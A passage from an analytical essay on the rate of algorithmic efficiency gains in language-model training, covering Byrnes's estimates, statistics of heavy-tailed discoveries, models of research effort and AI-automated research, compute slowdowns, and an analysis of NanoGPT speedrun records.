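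More than two advances may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. But a Forethought essay cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰, and in both, the gain grows with compute. The essay also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually harms large ones. If these studies are right, there are more than two major advances, and small experiments can be badly misleading about which innovations qualify.

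### How little may have changed since the Transformer

Byrnes used these experiments to argue that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably raised efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, at most 1.5x for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for tricks they left out, which multiply to 9x. He suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

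He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Methods that let models handle long texts seem important to him, but he could not find a measure of their value. Engineering work that gets more out of each chip can save a lot, but the savings are limited because no chip can run above 100% of its capacity. He thinks better data has mattered a great deal. Learning from human ratings and training in step-by-step reasoning changed what models can do in ways he does not count as efficiency.

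Byrnes therefore doubts Amodei's figure of 4x a year. That rate would compound to 16,000x over the seven years Amodei had worked on Transformer language models, and Byrnes could not explain even 3,000x. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips' full capacity as growth in compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. A commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, not a seven-year average. Byrnes changed his wording but still thought progress was unlikely to have been much slower in 2020, when easy improvements were more plentiful.

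As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600x in seven years. Byrnes splits this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. These factors are guesses that he chose to be consistent with his account, so they are not independent evidence for it. They do show that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on whether data is counted. On his figures, learning algorithms alone improved by 1.3x a year, and learning algorithms and data together by 1.7x.

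The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who listed methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that the field had produced more than 40 such innovations. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, supposedly gave a 2x gain by itself. The commenter disclosed that Claude had written most of the text. Gundlach replied that he knew of these methods but that his paper, like Ho and colleagues', covered only the period up to 2023. After this discussion, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

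The same commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thought better data was the more likely cause, since DeepMind had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, this 10x difference between developers is as large as the entire gain Byrnes attributes to seven years of better learning algorithms.

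Byrnes wrote that he had no experience training language models and had drafted the essay quickly. His 10x is best read as an informed guess about algorithms in the narrow sense. Another commenter objected that learning from human ratings and reasoning training are efficiency gains too, because a small model trained with them can match a larger one trained without them. The objection is right under the broad definition of algorithmic progress, and it leaves room for more large advances than Byrnes counts.

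### What a heavy tail does to an average

If discoveries have a heavy tail, random variation averages out more slowly than the square-root rule implies. A common model of such a tail sets the probability that a discovery's log gain X exceeds some value x at

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest gain and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large gains become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. The average is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Between 1 and 2, a long-run trend rate exists, but the variance formula N · E[x²] gives infinity.

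The size of the largest discovery explains what happens instead. Among N discoveries, the largest will be roughly the value that one discovery in N exceeds. Setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/N gives x = m · N^(1/α). The total of all the gains grows in proportion to N, so the largest one's share of it shrinks as

N^(1/α) / N = N^−(1 − 1/α)

When α is between 1 and 2, the few largest discoveries cause most of the variation, so the noise in the average shrinks at this rate too.

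| Tail exponent | Reduction in noise from 100 times more discoveries | Extra discoveries needed to reduce noise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 10x | 100 times more |
| 1.5 | 4.6x | 1,000 times more |
| 1.2 | 2.2x | 1,000,000 times more |

A short record also tends to understate the long-run rate of progress, because most short records include none of the rare, very large advances. The occasional short record that does include one overstates the rate by a lot.

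A good reply to this is that forecasters work with logarithms, which shrink large gains. Since ln 100 = 4.61 and ln 1.05 = 0.049, one 100x advance adds as much log-efficiency as about 94 gains of 5%. A field that finds 20 such gains a year would match the 100x advance in under five years.

Suppose the multipliers themselves, such as 1.2x or 10x, have a heavy tail with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1x. The probability that a multiplier exceeds e^y is then e^(−1.5y), so its logarithm follows an exponential distribution. The mean and standard deviation of that distribution are both 0.67. Because both are finite, the square-root rule still applies.

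The rule would fail only if the log gains themselves had a heavy tail. With α = 1.5 and a smallest gain of 5%, about one discovery in 900 would be worth 100x or more, and about one in 2,500 would be worth 10,000x or more. Discoveries in the second group would then be more than a third as common as those in the first. It is hard to believe that single ideas produce such large gains that often, which suggests that the variance of log gains is finite.

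The error in the trend rate can still be large. For a rough estimate, the variance formula can be applied to Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, with each of the three entries treated as one random event. The standard deviation of the total is then √(5.86² + 1.31² + 0.96²) = 6.1, against a total of 8.1. Over 11 years, this gives a trend rate of 0.74 a year with a standard error of 0.55. Converted from natural logs to yearly factors, the central estimate is 2.1x and the one-sigma range is 1.2x to 3.6x. By comparison, 11 years of data from a field with fifty small discoveries a year and a true rate of 3x would give a range of only 2.8x to 3.2x.

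This estimate is crude because three events are too few to show how often large advances occur, and because much of the Transformer's gain arrived gradually as compute grew. The gradual gain makes the trend look smoother but does not mean that more discoveries produced it.

### When the paradigm changes

These calculations assume that future discoveries will resemble past ones in size and frequency. Yudkowsky has long objected to such forecasts. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of mostly imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain, which he estimated at 10 trillion operations a second, by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI.

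According to Yudkowsky, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI would require at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky accepted that the hardware requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, and that available computing power must therefore eventually meet it, but he thought nobody could say when.

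Yudkowsky made a related point against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace for decades after computers matched human intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that because human researchers produce Moore's law, the trend should not continue unchanged once much faster machines do the research. The same reasoning applies to a trend in training efficiency. If researchers replace today's language models with something that learns in a different way, the rate at which they improved the old models is little help in predicting how fast they will improve the new ones.

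The main target of the essay was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, she gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. In a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that most of her disputed assumptions had held up better than her critics' alternatives, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Epoch AI cites his view that her forecast may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. This partly supports both sides, since the forecast was wrong about the quantity Yudkowsky considered hardest to know, but the error was in the slope of the trend and did not come from a change of paradigm.

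Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defended extrapolation in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. He argued that sudden jumps are uncommon when many people are trying hard to improve something, because someone usually builds a less impressive version first. Language models fit this argument in one respect, because the largest known change of architecture left no obvious break in the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted. But if the 91x estimate for 2017 is correct, the fit averaged out a jump of the kind that Christiano considered uncommon.

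Christiano's confidence did not depend on there being many algorithmic discoveries. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, he guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the AI of 2017 in about three years if they had 2017's hardware, data and software tools. On that view, researchers soon find the algorithms that the available computers and data allow. Byrnes largely agrees, and he takes the short list of major advances in language models as modest support. He makes an exception for new paradigms, which he thinks may be hard to discover.

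## The case that the trend follows growth in compute and research effort

If researchers soon find whatever algorithms the available computers allow, as Christiano guessed, the pace of algorithmic progress should depend on how fast computing power grows. The trend line would then be smooth because its inputs grew smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew twofold to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who extends the efficiency trend by calendar year assumes that compute and staff will keep growing like this. If that growth slows, the forecast should be based on the amount of compute and the number of researchers instead of the year.

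### Gains that grow with compute

Suppose an innovation saves proportionally more in larger training runs, so that its compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^k, where C is training compute and k is a constant above zero. Taking logarithms gives

ln(gain) = k · ln C + constant

so log-efficiency rises each year by k times the yearly rise in ln C. When compute grows 4.1x a year, ln C rises by 1.41. With an illustrative k of 0.2, log-efficiency rises by 0.28, which means that measured efficiency grows by 1.33x a year. Over ten years that makes 17x, although nobody has found anything new since the original innovation.

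If compute stops growing, so does the gain. Developers keep the savings they already have, but this source adds nothing more.

So a single discovery can keep the trend line straight, as in Byrnes's example, for as long as compute grows exponentially. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and modern Transformers imply a k of 0.28 if C is the LSTM's compute and 0.39 if it is the Transformer's. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the Transformer's advantage would grow 1.5x or 1.7x a year, which is between a third and a half of a 3x-a-year trend on a log scale. Both values depend on the same long extrapolation from tiny models as the rest of their reconstruction.

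### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every piece of text.

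Both figures are correct, but only the second helps much in planning the next training run, because developers already use Transformers and have already gained what they can from replacing LSTMs.

A forecaster who combines a scaling law with an efficiency trend can easily count the same improvement twice. A scaling law fitted to recent Transformers already includes their steeper improvement with compute, so multiplying its predictions by an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs would add the Transformer's advantage again. To avoid this, the forecaster has to use the same reference method for both.

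Measurements of the compute needed to reach one fixed level of capability, such as AlexNet's accuracy, do not have this problem. A Transformer needs less compute than an LSTM to reach a given level, and neither amount changes when someone trains a larger model. So if the compute needed for a fixed level keeps falling, developers are finding real improvements. The problem arises when researchers fit one rate to models of very different sizes, or keep moving to higher levels of capability as the old ones become too easy.

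### More effort for the same progress

Growing research effort can also keep a trend steady while progress becomes harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits long-run growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that effort was rising substantially and productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution had fallen by about 94%, a decline that the steady trend in chip density did not show.

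Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the paper's writers, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined ways to fit it to data. With A for efficiency and R for research effort, it is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder further improvement becomes as efficiency rises.

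For the growth rate to stay constant, A^(−β) · R^λ must stay constant too. Its logarithm changes each year by −β · g_A + λ · g_R, where g_A and g_R are the yearly increases in the logarithms of efficiency and effort. Setting that to zero gives

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The trend rate is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by a returns parameter, r. If r is 1 and effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. If effort grows by only 1.5x a year, the trend rate eventually falls to 1.5x.

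Cunningham and colleagues took r to be about 1 for AI. They used Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency grew 3x a year, and they assumed that research effort had grown at about the same rate because both staff and experimental compute had. These growth rates are only loosely comparable, because the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, the staff figures begin in 2022, and laboratories do not publish how they divide their research budgets.

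If effort stops growing altogether, progress continues but slows every year. Starting from a yearly log gain of g₀, the solution of the equation is

A(t) = (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

The table starts from a rate of 3x a year and keeps r at 1. It shows the accumulated gain if effort continues to triple, and the gain under two assumptions about λ and β if effort stays flat.

| Years | Effort triples yearly | Flat effort, λ = β = 0.5 | Flat effort, λ = β = 1 |
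|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.4x | 2.1x |
| 2 | 9x | 4.4x | 3.2x |
| 3 | 27x | 7.0x | 4.3x |
| 4 | 81x | 10x | 5.4x |

After four years, a forecast that extended the old line would be off by a factor of 8 to 15. The two flat-effort columns differ even though r is the same in both, so the historical ratio of the two growth rates is not enough to predict how quickly progress would fade.

The main difficulty with this account is that nobody is sure what to count as research effort. For a chess program, Erdil and colleagues ask whether to count only the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts so low. A count of researchers would also miss the computing power they use for experiments. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their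 study, but gave up because they could not identify all the research behind it, from generators to LEDs.

Erdil and colleagues suggest a basic test for any measure of effort, which is whether an equation that includes it predicts progress better than one that leaves effort out (λ = 0). Often, no available measure passes. Effort may still matter, because a steadily growing input is hard to tell apart from the passage of time. But the view that progress follows effort is better supported by economic reasoning and evidence from other industries than by any direct test on software. Smoothly growing effort also doesn't explain sudden jumps, such as the chess engine Stockfish's improvement in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

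### AI systems as researchers

Research effort can also come from AI systems. If it does, more efficient training produces more capable systems, which contribute more effort to the next round of improvements.

Suppose each 1% increase in efficiency adds f% to research effort, and hiring and chip purchases add g_outside to its logarithm each year. With r equal to 1, steady growth requires

g_A = g_outside + f · g_A, so g_A = g_outside / (1 − f)

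If f is zero and effort from outside triples each year, efficiency also triples each year. If f is 0.5, the log growth rate doubles, so efficiency grows 9x a year. The line bends upward, then straightens at the steeper slope. If f is greater than 1, growth never settles at a steady rate, and progress keeps accelerating even if companies stop hiring and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

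They estimated how close AI research is to that point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Among existing models, ECI is about 6.5 points higher when training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72), and they assumed that multiplying efficiency by e has the same effect. The feedback then reaches 1 if each additional point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value of f from a survey, published by Anthropic in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, and this gives an f of 0.56. Cunningham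 and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. They consider the 4x figure very likely too high, and METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x in its own survey of technical workers. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because experiments need computing power as well.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In his Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho's personal best guess is that efficiency improves by about 10x a year once post-training is included. If effort still grew by 3x, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% a point to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. If the whole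 fourfold benefit had come with the last eight points, each of them would have added 19%.

Even below the threshold for a runaway process, the old slope may not continue. With r at 1 and f at 0.56, a 3x trend would eventually become about 12x. That is an upper estimate, since it takes the 4x survey at face value.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though little of it measures discoveries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding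 models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expects the models to be useful, and means that measured research effort is growing faster than before. If efficiency does not improve faster in response, the returns to research effort must have fallen.

The newest result is more discouraging for the idea that AI can substitute for researchers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. Models can therefore gain many ECI points and still fall short as researchers.

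AI may also help with only part of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less useful in designing new architectures. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI made one of them need almost no compute and left the other unchanged, training would still need about half as much compute as before. Efficiency would grow quickly for a while and then slow again, unless AI began to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. METR's experiments with AI agents that try to speed up the training of a small language model fit this pattern, because the agents find easy improvements early and then run out of them sooner than people do.

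### Limits to working in parallel

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that running more AI researchers speeds up a laboratory only if it can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Most models of automated research assume instead that adding AI researchers always helps. But two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would, whereas two factories can make twice as many goods as one.

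Some of the work in AI research has to happen in order. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not make each run faster. Researchers also need the results of one experiment before they can choose the next. A million AI researchers would also have to find a million useful things to do, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

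New tools can raise this limit. Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, which lets one project make use of more computing power at once. He describes three possible outcomes if AI takes over research:

- If such tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right and progress can accelerate without limit.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates later and less sharply.
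- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, the trend rate may rise but does not keep rising.

In the third outcome, the trend would become a new straight line with a steeper slope. We can't tell from past growth rates which outcome to expect, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring at what group size additional agents stop helping. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for a lasting acceleration depends on an assumption that hardly anyone has tested.

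### If compute growth slows

Compute growth has not yet slowed enough to test any of this. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Long construction times and local opposition are two reasons to expect growth in compute to slow. xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to three years for very large data centres, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

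Under the scale-dependent account, efficiency growth would drop as soon as growth in the largest training runs slowed. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year while training compute, C, grows 4.1x a year. Part of that efficiency growth comes from one old innovation whose gain is proportional to C^k. The rest comes from new discoveries, which continue at the same pace.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Efficiency growth if k = 0.2 | Efficiency growth if k = 0.39 |
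|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| 2x | 2.6x | 2.3x |
| None | 2.3x | 1.7x |

If compute stayed flat, four years of algorithmic progress would total about 26x or 9x instead of 81x. Effective compute would fall much further short, because it would also lose the 280-fold increase in physical compute that four years of growth at 4.1x a year would have brought.

A slowdown in research effort would act more gradually. Its effect would also depend on compute for experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used only about 10%. A company could stop enlarging its models and still run more experiments. If its total compute stopped growing, its experiments would stop growing too, but it could keep hiring researchers. If researchers and experiments each made up half of research spending and only the number of researchers kept tripling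 each year, effort would grow by √3, or 1.7x a year. With r at 1, the trend rate would fall towards 1.7x over several years.

Less compute might also make good ideas harder to recognise. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson estimates that methods like this, whose value is clear only with large amounts of compute, have produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives.

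Tom Davidson, who helped define the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outsiders can afford. Both could be right about the past, but they would disagree about what would happen if those mid-sized experiments stopped growing as well.

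### Progress at a fixed scale

The strongest evidence against tying progress too closely to compute is that small training runs have also become much more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. This comparison holds capability fixed, so growing compute cannot create the appearance of progress. Byrnes's breakdown of a similar 600-fold fall in cost attributes only about 100x to algorithms, data and engineering, which is still 1.9x a year.

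In an Epoch AI essay, Ho compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The latter does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies efficiency gains of 2x to 5x a year. Some of the improvement may come from developers preparing their training data with such tests in mind.

Josephson's team also found gains at small scale. They trained a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with three changes to how the model rescales its signals, marks word order and calculates attention. Together these gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5x. But Gundlach and colleagues note that one of the three, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5x may not be a pure saving in training compute. At larger scale, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on restricted chips, while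 Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better ones. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale, so even DeepSeek needed a good deal of compute to benefit from them.

These cases show that efficiency can improve without making a particular training run larger, but they leave open what would happen if nobody's compute grew. The people who improved small models could use methods, data and model outputs from laboratories whose budgets were rising every year.

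Cunningham and colleagues propose a simple model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A equals T, and after that they achieve nothing until compute grows. If this model is right, even a huge increase in research effort would soon stop producing gains if compute stayed fixed. But researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because funding went to large runs. If compute stayed fixed for years, they would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from past data how well that search would go, because the leading laboratories have never had to rely on it.

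## How large individual discoveries are

Whether discoveries average out to a steady rate depends on how much compute each one saves. This is hard to tell from finished models. The best public record of individual gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the least time. Nearly every improvement since May 2024 has a date, a measured gain and published code.

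### The rules of the speedrun

Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model until its loss, or average prediction error, is 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of web text. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, reached that loss in 45 minutes and was the contest's starting point. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the project's home page (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training text. Because results vary from run to run, they must repeat a run enough times to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

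The fixed target rules out gains that come only from larger training runs. The contest measures time instead of computation, but the two have mostly fallen together. When the record was 2 minutes 20 seconds, 19 times faster than at the start, training used one-fourteenth as much text on a model of roughly the same size.

### Seventy-six improvements

In April 2026, METR published an analysis of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR used Claude Code to help sort them by how hard each idea was to find. A shallow change might be a new software library or a different setting. A moderate change takes some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speedup of about 21x, or 88% of the total gain on a log scale. Deep ideas and one breakthrough, the Muon optimiser,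 account for most of the remaining 1.5x.

That seems to favour the view that progress comes from many small steps, but an idea can be easy to apply and still save a lot of training time. One contestant cut the training time by 30% mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released library for calculating attention efficiently. METR counts this as a relatively shallow contribution because other people had done the difficult work.

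The times themselves are a better guide to size. The first record is the 45-minute baseline, so 76 improvements produced a total log gain of ln(45/1.43) = 3.45. The average is 0.045 per record, or a speedup of 4.6%. These were the five largest:

| Record | Date | Main change | Speedup | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the network and its starting values | 1.47x | 11% |
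| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43x | 10% |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention | 1.43x | 10% |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, two smaller changes | 1.32x | 8% |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 1.26x | 7% |

The five largest records multiply to a 5.0x gain, which is 47% of the total gain on a log scale. The other 71 records multiply to 6.3x. No record reached 2x, and only the five largest reached 1.2x, the size of the smallest kind of discovery Amodei described.

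The gains are uneven, but no single improvement here comes close to the 72% share that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the Transformer. The five largest all fall among the first 20 improvements and account for 59% of the log gain from those 20. If log gains followed an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, the largest five of 20 would account for 58% on average. Twenty values are too few to identify a distribution, but these are consistent with one in which random gains average out.

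A record can contain several discoveries or only part of one. Record 5 bundled four changes, so each must have contributed less than 1.47x on average. Contestants developed Muon over three records, introducing it in record 3, improving it in record 4 and dividing its extra work among the eight chips in record 6. The gains from those records multiply to 1.63x, which would make Muon the largest single idea in the contest, at 14% of the total log gain. This fits Hanson's remark that a big idea usually needs smaller ones before it works well.

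The contest's second track shows how much the apparent size of a discovery depends on which track is examined. Contestants in this track train a 350-million-parameter model to a lower loss than in the first, and the baseline time was 5.8 hours. In January 2025, Keller Jordan, who runs the project, scaled up the methods from the first track and cut the time to 29.3 minutes in one step. By April the record was 24.5 minutes. The January step accounts for 93% of the improvement over the period on a log scale, although the methods behind it had taken about 20 separate records to develop. The second track alone would therefore suggest that progress came from one enormous discovery.

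### Small steps at a changing pace

Most of the steps were small, but the rate of improvement was not constant. The table below divides the record into three periods. The second period starts at 3.01 minutes, slightly above the final time of the first, because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software.

| Period | Improvements | Speedup | Equivalent yearly rate | Average gain per record |
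|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 15.3x | 60x | 15% |
| January to October 2025 | 20 | 1.29x | 1.4x | 1.3% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 36 | 1.64x | about 3.3x | 1.4% |

A forecaster who extended the first period's line for another 14 months would have predicted a further 120x gain, but the actual gain was 2.1x. Switching to the slower line in October 2025 would have led them to predict a gain of about 1.15x by March, which would have been too low.

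To test whether the early burst could have been luck, suppose the 76 gains had fallen on random dates over the 22 months. If p is the fraction of the period that has passed and x is the log gain of each record, the expected total log gain by then is p · Σx, with variance p(1 − p) · Σx². The first eight months are 36% of the period, and Σx² is about 0.66, so the expected log gain for those months is 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The actual gain was 2.73, more than three standard deviations higher. Choosing the dividing date after seeing the data exaggerates this difference somewhat, but the data are still hard to reconcile with a constant process.

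Much of the early progress was catching up, because Karpathy's baseline reproduced a 2019 model and contestants could improve it with methods that other researchers had published since. METR found only one invention, Muon, among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, directly imported ideas gave a 6.7x improvement, adapted ideas gave 3.0x and invented ideas gave 1.6x. On a log scale, inventions made up less than a seventh of the progress.

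The yearly rate therefore depends on which years one counts. A gain of 31x in 22 months is about 6.6x a year. But if the contest largely recovered improvements that the field had made since GPT-2, spreading the gain over the seven years from 2019 is fairer, and gives 1.6x a year. METR cites separate analyses in which Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both estimated the yearly gain in computation since GPT-2 at 1.6x to 1.7x. Their totals differ more, with Whitfill estimating a 707x reduction in training time on fixed hardware, including gains from running the chips more efficiently, and Gundlach estimating a cost reduction of about 75x.

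Progress of 1.6x a year would be well below the 3x that many forecasts assume. But the speedrun keeps the data fixed and the model size roughly fixed, so it excludes two of the ways developers have saved compute.

Once contestants had used up the published methods, gains became much smaller. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a blog post by a student at Yale, describes how hard further gains were to find by May 2026. The student and two classmates tried about two dozen kinds of change, including new optimisers, activation functions and training schedules. About a third failed in their first trial run. Many of the others failed because the component being replaced already worked well with the rest of the program. Four optimisers, for instance, needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, but the whole training run was shorter than that.

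The change that worked was a small addition. In a Transformer, attention gives each token information from other tokens, but its output also repeats some of the information the model already has about the token itself. The students subtracted the repeated part. Their first version fell just short of the target, so they let the model learn how much to subtract in each part of the network. This added 36 adjustable numbers and about 15 lines of code, and shortened training by 30 steps. The record fell from 81.8 seconds to 81.2, a 0.7% improvement. The students' explanation is that an addition only has to be better than nothing, while a replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months.

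Records came more often after October 2025, at about seven a month instead of two, while the average gain per record hardly changed between the second and third periods. Exhaustion therefore doesn't explain the faster pace. The evidence here favours the view that progress follows effort, and a handful of people supplied most of that effort. One volunteer, ClassicLarry, set nine of the 20 records in the second period. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), announced in January 2026, describes a way to give the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. The record cut training from 1,765 steps to 1,600 and saved 5.6 seconds, including half a second from fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced. Because so much depends on a few volunteers, the rate of progress can change when one of them has more free time.

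### What a 1% gain costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much work the improvements had taken. It interviewed two leading contributors about six records that together gained 9.8%. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on these records, or 14 hours per 1% gain. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. Its final estimate was 16 hours per 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

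Before about record 19, a 1% gain cost about $200. The cost then rose twelvefold, partly because most early contestants were applying ideas that other people had spent years developing, and METR did not count those people's time. METR estimates that inventing an idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as importing one.

After record 19, no improvement exceeded 8%. METR found that the average effort needed for a 1% gain stayed stable even as contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. In the equation for research effort, this would put β, which measures how much harder progress becomes, close to zero. If the effort per 1% gain stayed the same, a threefold gain would take 110 steps of 1% and about 1,760 hours of work, or roughly one person's working year.

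This is the best evidence in the contest for a steady relationship between effort and progress, but the measurement of effort is weak. The language model's estimates agreed poorly with the contributors' own. For one record, the model's estimate was about seven hours, while the contributor reported 40. The uncertainty in METR's correction factor alone gives a range of about 11 to 26 hours for each 1%. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Divided among his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each. METR itself doubts that the hours needed for each 1% would stay constant over a wider range.

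Even if the average time needed for a given gain is stable, it varies widely between individual discoveries. One contributor gained 1.3% in five hours by changing a line of code. Another record took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, or about 14 times as many hours per 1% gained.

### Failures and missing discoveries

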